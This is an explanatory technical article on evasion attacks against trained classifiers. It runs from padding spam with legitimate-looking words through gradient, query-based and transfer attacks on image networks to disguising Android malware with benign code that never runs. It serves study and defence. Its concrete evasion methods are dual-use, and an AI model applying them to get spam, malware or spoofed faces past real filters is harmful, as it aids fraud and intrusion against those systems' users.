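# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers and the spoofing of face and voice verification

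## What an evasion attack on a trained classifier is

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier already in use gives the answer the attacker wants. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malicious and harmless, or photographs into "the account holder" and "somebody else". Spammers and malware writers profit when an input is put in the wrong category, as does anyone who tries to open a bank account using another person's face. In an evasion attack, they change only the input they submit, not the program or the examples it learned from. Tampering with the training is called a poisoning attack and has different remedies.

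### Features, score and threshold

To classify a message, a spam filter first turns it into features, which are properties that software can check or count. In the early 2000s these were mostly words. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, describes the usual scheme, in which the software records which words, phrases and header details a message contains, as yes-or-no values or as numbers, and ignores their order. The classifier then combines the features into one number, the score, and compares it with a fixed threshold.

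Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define a linear classifier by a weight for each feature and a threshold T. The classifier flags an input x when the weighted sum of its features, w·x, is greater than T. Lowd and Meek call the distance between the sum and T the gap. To get a blocked message through, a spammer must lower the sum by at least the gap.

A toy filter scores only four words. "Free" adds 2.0 to the score and "winner" adds 1.5, while "meeting" subtracts 1.2 and "agenda" subtracts 1.4. Every message starts at −1, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0.

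| Scored words in the message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| free, winner | 2.0 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 | blocked |
| free, winner, meeting | 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3 | blocked |
| free, winner, meeting, agenda | 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 | delivered |
| free, meeting, agenda | −0.1 − 1.5 = −1.6 | delivered |

The third row is an evasion attack. The weights and the threshold are the same as in the first row. The recipient reads the same sales pitch about winning something free, with the words "meeting" and "agenda" out of place at the bottom.

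The weights are set during training, when a learning algorithm looks for values that sort messages people have already labelled with few errors. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, called naive Bayes the de facto standard for spam filtering. In naive Bayes, a word's weight is roughly the natural logarithm of how many times more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. A weight of +2.0 means the word is about seven times as frequent in spam, and −1.4 means it is about four times as frequent in legitimate mail. Once deployed, the filter applies the same weights to new, unlabelled messages until somebody retrains it.

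Evasion exploits that arrangement. The filter learned from its training data that "agenda" tends to appear in honest mail, but anybody can type "agenda". John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, wrote on a Python mailing list that Bayesian filters are open to attack because they accept a legitimate-looking word wherever it appears in the message (*spam classification breaker*, 2004).

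If the operator lowered the threshold to −0.5, the toy filter would catch the disguised spam in the third row, but it would also block "Are you free for a meeting?", which scores 2.0 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.2. Blocking real mail is the worse mistake, and in their experiments Dalvi and colleagues weighted it 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting one spam through. So the operator can't lower the threshold much, and a patient attacker can adjust spam to score below it.

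### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the vocabulary. It places evasion at the deployment stage and classes it as an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker forces the system to produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective instead of the system's intended one. Attacks on availability, by contrast, stop other people from using the system, and attacks on privacy extract information about the model or its training data. A spammer who gets a message past a spam filter leaves the filter working normally for everyone else, which is part of why evasion can go unnoticed. The taxonomy lists evasion among attacks on predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, and treats the manipulation of chatbots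 through their prompts separately.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. NIST calls these attacks untargeted and targeted. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, prefers "error-generic" and "error-specific", because older papers used "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or sample. The distinction matters only when a classifier has more than two categories. A spam filter has two, so any message it doesn't label as spam counts as legitimate. Biggio and Roli describe tests on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which distinguished 28 kinds of object. In one test, the system classified a slightly altered picture of a laundry detergent as a cup. An attacker who only wanted the robot to miss the detergent could have accepted any of the other 27 labels, and would have aimed for the closest. Similarly, someone trying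 to fool a face recognition system may want to go unrecognised or to pass as a specific other person.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, which in the toy filter are the weights. A white-box attacker knows all four, and can see from the weights that "agenda" lowers the score more than any other word. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm, and can collect similar mail, train a surrogate model on it and plan the attack against that model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. They say white-box analysis mainly serves defenders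 who want to know how bad the worst case is.

Biggio and Roli argue that a black-box attacker has to know, or find out, roughly what kind of feature counts, although researchers sometimes describe black-box attacks as needing no knowledge at all. Their example is a malware detector that measures what a program does when it runs. An attacker who pads the file with code that never executes changes nothing that the detector measures, and so learns nothing from its output. Their argument seems right, and it also applies to the toy filter, where a spammer who did not know that words matter could waste thousands of messages on changing the font.

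The only capability every evasion attack needs is control over the input. NIST calls this "testing data control", where testing data means whatever reaches the deployed model. Black-box evasion also uses query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidence scores. Control over the input is always limited because the altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware has to keep its malicious function, and a spammer, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, will not edit an email to the point where it no longer helps to sell the product. Deleting both "free" and "winner" from the toy message gives it a score of −1, so the filter will deliver it, but the message will no longer promote anything.

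### From word lists to gradients

Spammers were evading trained classifiers before researchers studied such attacks. Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays had popularised Bayesian filters, noted in August 2003 that there are only two ways past such a filter, more good words or fewer bad ones, and that spammers were trying both. The tricks were failing, and *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) put the filtering rate at over 99.7%. Graham had also argued that they were likely to fail because a spammer cannot know the words that would outweigh a sales pitch, which are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms used in the recipient's work.

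At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming showed that a spammer could find them out. The account is in a later article, in which Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attempts against POPFile. Adding random words to a short spam got 0.04% of the messages delivered, so Graham was right about guessing. The other attempt used feedback. Each message carried a web bug, a remote image that reports back to the sender when it loads, and every time a message got through, Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words it had contained. After 10,000 messages to a single user, a small set of words emerged that would carry a spam past the filter. Graham-Cumming judged the attack impractical, and switching off remote images stops it. In the mailing-list post he mentioned a cheaper and less effective source, the web pages around a person's email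 address: of the uncommon words near his own, about 40% pointed purely to legitimate mail. (His name for all this was "poisoning". The current name is evasion, since the added words worked on the filter as it stood.)

The attack's success depended heavily on the filter. Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu padded one short spam email with common English words, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words, and ran them through two popular filters. With 100 added words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. CRM114 caught every variant, even with 400 added words. Critics objected that the test emails had almost no header information, which real filters rely on, so the SpamBayes figure may well overstate the danger.

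Dalvi and colleagues first treated the problem formally the same year, as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalised for every change. They let the adversary add up to 20 words to each of 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. Naive Bayes missed between 94 and 165 of the unaltered messages, depending on how heavily the experimenters penalised the blocking of real mail, and all 481 of the altered ones. A version of the classifier that anticipated the adversary's best move missed between 93 and 164 of the altered messages. This result rests on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's penalties and methods completely.

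Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker without that knowledge. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, then simulated an attacker who has one spam message, one legitimate message and an account to send test messages to. The attacker's algorithm starts from a message that gets through and edits it back towards the spam, undoing one change at a time or swapping two changes for one, and keeps each edit only if the message still passes. They proved that the result never needs more than twice the smallest possible number of changes, and in the tests it never needed more than one and a half times the minimum. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words and took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. That is a lot of mail to send to one account,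 but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer messages. The attack also failed to start in 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other.

In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, presented a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in general, not just spam filters. It covered both attacks during training and attacks on the finished system, a division that NIST's scheme still uses.

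All the classifiers evaded so far had been linear, and people came to believe that nonlinear ones, whose score is not a simple sum, would be harder to evade. In 2013 the researchers Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that the most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the samples. They suspected that the nonlinearity itself was protecting the detector. Biggio and Roli recount that Biggio's group noticed the attack suited linear classifiers and designed one for nonlinear classifiers instead. The new attack follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features move the score fastest, and it evaded both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had trusted, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of a robust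 classifier unless the attack was designed for that classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues independently found gradient-based attacks in the same period, while studying what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected a different background or a reshaped object. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the name is still used.

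The requirement that the change be invisible is a convention of image research and not part of the definition of evasion. Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed the main misconception about evasion attacks. The smallest change that alters the classifier's answer is the right measure of how sensitive a network is, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and will usually push the input as far into the wrong category as the task allows. Vassilev and colleagues also tie imperceptibility to computer vision and note that other fields have other limits: altered text has to keep its meaning, and altered network traffic or program files have to remain valid.

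The toy filter shows why an attacker would want the margin. The message that scores −0.1 gets through only if the attacker has the weights right. If the weights came from a surrogate model that subtracts 1.4 for "agenda", and the real filter subtracts 1.2, the score becomes +0.1 and the filter blocks the message. Removing "winner" is a larger change that any reader could see, but that version's score rises from −1.6 to −1.4, so it still gets through.

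## How a misclassified input is computed

The toy filter has four weights, so a spammer who can see them can work out on paper the easiest way to evade it. A network that sorts photographs takes in about 150,000 numbers and combines them through millions of weights, so an attacker needs an algorithm to find which changes to the input move the network towards a wrong answer. An attacker who has the weights can calculate this exactly. Anyone else must estimate it from the target's outputs or use changes calculated on another model.

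### Descending the score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote evasion as an optimisation problem, in work they had first presented in 2013. Their classifier computes a score g(x) and labels x malicious when the score is zero or higher, and legitimate when it is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x and looks for the altered sample x′ with the lowest score:

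minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ D

Here d measures the distance between two samples, and D is the largest change the attacker can make. In spam filtering, d could be the number of changed words. The attacker aims for the lowest score, rather than any score below zero, to leave a safety margin.

Gradient descent solves the problem in small steps. It calculates the gradient of g at the current point and moves the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If that takes the sample farther than D from x, it moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when another step would hardly lower the score. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same list of weights everywhere, so the attack changes the most heavily weighted feature as much as possible before changing the next.

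Nonlinear classifiers are harder, because training fixes the shape of g only where there are training samples. In the empty regions between and beyond them, g can take almost any value. A descent that wanders into such a region may come to rest on a flat stretch where the score is still positive. If the attacker is working with a surrogate model, there is a second danger: a low score in an empty region says little about how the real classifier will score the same sample. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the sample towards known benign ones:

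minimise g(x′) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x′ coincides with xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how densely benign samples lie around x′. The weight λ sets how much that density counts. Including the density term makes the path less direct, so the attack usually needs more changes to reach the same score. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered a "3" until the classifier labeled it a "7". The result barely resembled a 7 without the density term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it.

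The main experiment attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords, such as /OpenAction or /Comment, occurred in a file. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, while the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 benign files, trained the detectors on half of them, and set each detector to flag 0.5% of the benign ones.

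A linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, missed almost every malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. The first keyword added was usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. A nonlinear SVM took more keywords to evade. Neural networks looked much more robust, but largely because their score was flat far from the boundary, so the descent had no slope to follow. Adding the density term gave the descent a slope, and the attack then succeeded far more often against both the nonlinear SVM and the neural networks. The same term hindered the attack on the linear SVM because the less direct path took more keywords.

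A grey-box attacker did nearly as well after having the target label 100 files and training a surrogate on them. The corpus was small, and Biggio and colleagues changed keyword counts, arguing that a matching file is easy to build. That is plausible when the attacker only adds objects to a PDF, but they concede that other kinds of features are much harder to translate back into a working file.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, looked at the flat regions from the defender's side. They trained two nonlinear SVMs on the same toy data and varied only γ, which controls how quickly a training sample's influence fades with distance. Both classified the test data perfectly. At γ = 100, plain gradient descent moved two sample points across the boundary, but at γ = 10,000 the same points moved away from it or needed many more steps.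 On digits and spam, a small decrease in γ could sharply raise the attack's success rate. Han and Rubinstein present a high γ as a defence that takes little effort, but it defends against plain descent, and flattening the score does not remove the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For classifiers with several categories, they also found a more effective attack, which follows the ratio of two category scores instead of a single score.

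### Gradient methods for images

An image network computes a number called a logit for each category, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss L, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image's pixels to increase the loss.

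To keep the altered image close to the original, the attacker needs a way to measure the perturbation, which is the difference between the two. Researchers mostly use three measures. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

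Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, given the correct label y. The attacker runs the image through the network, works backwards to get the gradient, and keeps only its signs. Each pixel value goes up by ε if increasing it would raise the loss, and down by ε otherwise. In the best-known example, the network recognised a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts that after a change of 0.007 per pixel value, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues note that 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after the network's conversion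 of pixel values. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, which people can see but which leaves the digits easy to read. One network then misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single step relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction in which it set out. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and checks the direction again after each:

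xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attacker starts from a random point within the limits, repeats the step until the loss levels off, then restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

A gradient-based search could easily miss the most damaging perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly identical. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated points with higher loss that the search never reached.

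Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. They fixed the wrong label t in advance and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(largest logit other than t − logit of t, −κ)

The function f is positive while any other label scores higher than the target t, and it reaches zero when t's score equals the highest of the others. With κ = 0, raising t's score further does not reduce f. With a larger κ, the search continues until t's score exceeds every other label's by at least κ, which makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger change to the input. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing the misclassification.

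The procedure replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search can adjust w freely while the image stays valid. It then runs gradient descent for up to 10,000 iterations with a trial value of c, and repeats this with other values in a binary search for the smallest c that works. Finally, it rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding undoes the attack, it adjusts single values until the image is misclassified again.

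The choice of f affects how much distortion the attack needs. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions, and the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one earlier work had most often suggested for attacks. When a network assigns a label very high probability, that loss, unlike the logits, is almost flat around the image. Its average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient grows, and the search overshoots.

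The table gives their results for Inception v3, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Each cell shows the average L∞ change among successful attacks and the share of all attacks that succeeded. The iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent without the random starts.

| Method | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Least likely label |
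|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |

If any wrong label will do, all three methods can cause a misclassification by changing each pixel value by about one step, so the fast gradient sign method is the obvious choice. It is nearly useless for producing a particular label. The Carlini and Wagner attack was at least ten times slower than the gradient sign methods, but it took no more than a few minutes per image.

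### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score, w·x, to explain why small changes to an input can cause a misclassification. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the score by w·η. If each feature may change by at most e, the score increases most when every feature moves by e in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is e times the sum of the absolute weights, or e·m·n for n features with an average absolute weight of m. If e and m stay fixed, the increase is proportional to the number of features.

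A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and e is 2/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the score is a logarithm of odds, as in the naive Bayes filter, this multiplies the odds by more than 100,000. With only 100 features, the same e and the same weights would move the score by less than 0.01. Random noise of the same size has little effect even on the large picture, because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.03. A classifier can therefore label grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify a picture with a perturbation too faint to see.

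Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The success of the one-step method supports this argument, as does a measurement by Carlini and Wagner. They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

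*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method calculates exactly where a line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. The original and adversarial images lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The results rule out the strict version, in which one linear piece contains both images. But a network's output can still change almost linearly along a path across many short pieces with similar slopes, so the two measurements are compatible, and the argument that many small changes add up survives in a looser form.

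Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues look for the cause of adversarial examples in the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust ones. In the toy filter, "agenda" behaves like a non-robust feature.

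To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen label, then gave the image that label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all images of one category received the same wrong label, so whatever a person could see in them pointed to a wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. It must therefore have learned something about real images from the perturbations, which means they were not meaningless noise.

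The linear account predicts that vulnerability should grow with the number of inputs and that less linear models should resist attacks better. The non-robust features account predicts that separately trained networks should make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data, and that cleaning the data should help without any change to the network or the training method. Ilyas and colleagues tested both predictions of the non-robust features account. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled set also misclassified adversarial examples made on the original network most often. When the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a robust network, ordinary training produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial images. Both accounts can be true, because a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels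 can be a reliable clue, yet a tiny change to each pixel can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues do not say that non-robust features explain every case. They cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they are, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

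A more recent explanation is based on superposition, the tendency of a network to represent more features than it has neurons, which makes the features overlap and interfere with each other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit this interference, but also states that no explanation is widely accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features. On an artificial dataset whose features were labeled in advance as robust or non-robust, training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, leaving fewer features to overlap.

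### Working from scores

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient if the target returns a score for each label. In the usual formulation, given in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero before the attacker runs out of permitted queries.

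The obvious method is to change one pixel value at a time and watch the margin, but for a picture with 150,528 values that takes 150,528 queries per step. Attackers save queries by changing all the values at once in random directions u₁ to u_q:

estimated gradient = (1/q) · Σ [M(x + σuᵢ) − M(x)]/σ · uᵢ

M is the margin and σ is a small distance. A direction that raises the margin a lot gets a large weight in the sum, and the attacker then moves the input in the direction opposite to the sum. Using few directions gives a crude estimate, but that is often good enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an earlier attack, SignHunter, in which the correct signs for the top 20 to 30% of the gradient were enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

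Other attacks do not use the gradient. They make a random change to the input, query the classifier and keep the change if the margin has shrunk. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this rule as common. Square Attack (2020) applies it to square blocks of pixels and, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), has a high success rate with only a few dozen queries. The number of queries needed depends on what the attacker may change. The attack in *STROKE* (2026) covers small parts of the picture, about 1 or 2% of its area in the main comparison, and reaches high success rates within a few thousand queries.

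### Working from labels

Many services return only a label. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give cloud vision services and biometric recognisers as examples. Almost all small changes to an input then leave the output unchanged, so the attacker learns something only near the decision boundary, where the label flips. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer also saw only labels, and worked from a message that got through the filter back towards the spam. The Boundary Attack of 2018 similarly starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary in random steps, gradually getting closer to the original, though most of the steps are wasted. HopSkipJump, from 2020, samples points around its position on the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a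 step, and then uses a binary search to return to the boundary on the side nearest the original.

Another family of attacks searches for the best direction in which to change the image. For a direction v from the original image, let r(v) be the distance at which the label first changes. The attacker wants the v with the smallest r(v). Measuring r(v) takes a binary search, so comparing many directions this way would take many queries. An attack called Sign-OPT needs only one query per comparison. It turns v slightly and queries the point at the old distance along the new direction. If the classifier gets that point wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. The attack typically tries 200 such turns, adds up the results and moves v accordingly.

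RayS restricts the search further, to perturbations that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount. It starts with every value raised, then reverses the sign of the change for half the values at a time, then a quarter, then an eighth, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. This works reasonably well because neighbouring pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign.

*Random Logit Scaling* puts the number of queries an attack needs at dozens with scores and thousands with labels only. Work from 2025 and 2026 has been narrowing the gap. Xu and colleagues added momentum, so that each step also uses the direction of earlier ones, and their attack needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks. Liu and colleagues improved the starting direction by choosing it from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, which requires no queries. They aim at limits below 100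 queries, where an attack that starts in a random direction has little chance to recover. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) allows a version of HopSkipJump 360 or 720 queries per image. That version changes an image generator's internal description of the picture, with no limit on the size of the change, so its query counts are not directly comparable with those of attacks that must stay within a small pixel limit. An operator can cap or monitor queries, so an attack that needs 500 is a different threat from one that needs 50,000.

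### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it, the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and does not query the target while computing the adversarial example. The attacker runs projected gradient descent or a similar method on the surrogate and hopes that the target will misclassify the result too. A safety margin helps, as it did with the toy filter. Carlini and Wagner used κ to produce examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these examples also fooled a network trained with a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

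Many published tests make transfer look easier than it is, because attacker and target share training data. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem when they tested the services of large technology companies and did not know what data to train a surrogate on. For three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they then collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google, and varied the network design and the proportion of the two classes. In about 13,000 tests, a mismatch between surrogate and target in any of these respects noticeably weakened the attacks. Simple image obfuscation, which needs no surrogate, was an effective alternative.

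*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticises the usual test for a different reason: its rules are too permissive. The test accepts any wrong label and allows each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, eight times the e in the calculation above. A convenient choice of surrogate can then be enough to produce a high success rate, so the test can overestimate how well an attack transfers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of works, likewise warns that the lack of a common standard may have biased comparisons.

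Choosing a good surrogate is also partly guesswork. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether networks that resist white-box attacks well make better surrogates. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their resistance, drew surrogates from across the ranking and ran nine attacks. It found no consistent relationship between a network's resistance and how well attacks transferred from it, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack.

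An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In a second version of their attack, Xu and colleagues take the surrogate's gradient as a first guess and correct it with queries. Liu and colleagues caution that such combinations lose much of their advantage when the surrogate's design differs strongly from the target's.

### Surviving a change of angle and light

All these methods assume that the classifier receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. An attacker who holds a printed picture up to a camera can't ensure this, because the angle, distance, lighting and sensor noise all change the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner note that some adversarial examples still work after being photographed, but a perturbation computed for one exact view may fail in another.

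Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), deals with this by optimising for many views at once. The attacker chooses a range T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size, changes of brightness and added noise, and looks for the x′ that does best on average:

maximise the average over t in T of log P(target label | t(x′))

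A limit on the average distance between t(x′) and t(x) keeps the altered object looking like the original. In each round, the algorithm draws a few transformations at random and applies each to the current x′. For each transformation, it calculates how every pixel of x′ affects the result. It then averages these gradients and uses the average to update x′.

The averaging favors perturbations that cover broad areas over fine patterns. If the weights in the 224-by-224 example alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 from one pixel to the next, fine stripes of raised and lowered pixels increase the score by 11.8 when the camera lines up perfectly. When the camera is off by one pixel, each raised value falls on a negative weight and the score drops by about 11.8. The gradient averaged over the two positions is zero at every pixel, so the algorithm does not produce the stripes and applies the permitted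 change to broader areas where the weights keep the same sign.

Such patterns are coarser, and the attacker has fewer to choose from, so the change usually has to be larger, which makes it easier to see. That may not matter to an attacker who fools face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, since the frames only have to look like glasses. The attacker still needs gradients, from the target itself or from a surrogate, and has to guess in advance the range of conditions in which the pattern will be used. A wider range requires a stronger perturbation, and a pattern optimised for daylight and a frontal view may fail in the evening or from the side.

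## How spam, phishing pages and malware get past filters

Any combination of pixel values makes a valid image, so an attacker can write the result of a gradient search directly into an image file. An altered spam message or phishing page must still be convincing, and altered malware must still run, but many of the changes an algorithm would choose prevent this. This is one reason criminals' tricks look so different from those in research papers.

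### Changing the features and changing the file

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write a malware detector's first step as x = φ(z), where z is the program and x is its list of features. In their terms, a feature-space attack is a search for a change to x that makes the classifier decide wrongly. Only a problem-space attack, which changes z itself, produces a file that the attacker can send.

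An attacker who wants to change an image's score can trace the desired change back to individual pixels. This is harder with software, where detectors typically check whether an app contains a certain permission, web address or function call. These checks have no gradient, and an attacker cannot reverse them to turn a list of features into a program, because different programs can share the same list and some lists match no working program.

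Pierazzi and colleagues describe four requirements for changing a real object to evade a classifier. The attacker needs a way to make the change automatically, such as a tool that adds code without removing any. The altered object must keep its meaning or function, and it should look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any cleaning before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. An earlier attack on Android detectors did not meet this last requirement. It added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and a defender can find unused permissions and remove them.

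Even a change that meets all four conditions rarely has only the intended effect. To add one function call, the attacker must also add valid parameters and the code that the call depends on, and the detector may count those too. If δ is the change the attacker computed and T is the edit meant to produce it, the edited program has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. These follow no gradient, so they can help or hurt. Suppose a linear detector subtracts 1.0 for a call that is common in harmless apps, but the code around the call brings in three features worth +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3. The edit then raises the score by 0.2, and the program looks more malicious than before. If the attacker has already computed the best possible δ, the real file can at most match it.

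A real attack is possible only if a feature-space attack succeeds, but a successful feature-space attack does not guarantee a real one. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that it does when every permitted change to the features can be made through some valid edit. This condition holds for pixels in a digital picture but usually not for software.

They then showed that an attacker can overcome these obstacles for Android malware. They attacked DREBIN, a linear support vector machine that classifies apps by the permissions, web addresses, components and other items they contain, and assumed that the attacker knew the model completely. For each of the 500 features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, the attack extracted up to five working pieces of code from real harmless apps. It inserted each piece into a nearly empty test app to estimate its side effects. The attack then added to each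 malicious app the pieces that would lower its score most, using enough of them for DREBIN to classify the app as harmless. It put the added code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never ran and the malware worked as before. Analysis software cannot easily recognise that the condition is always false.

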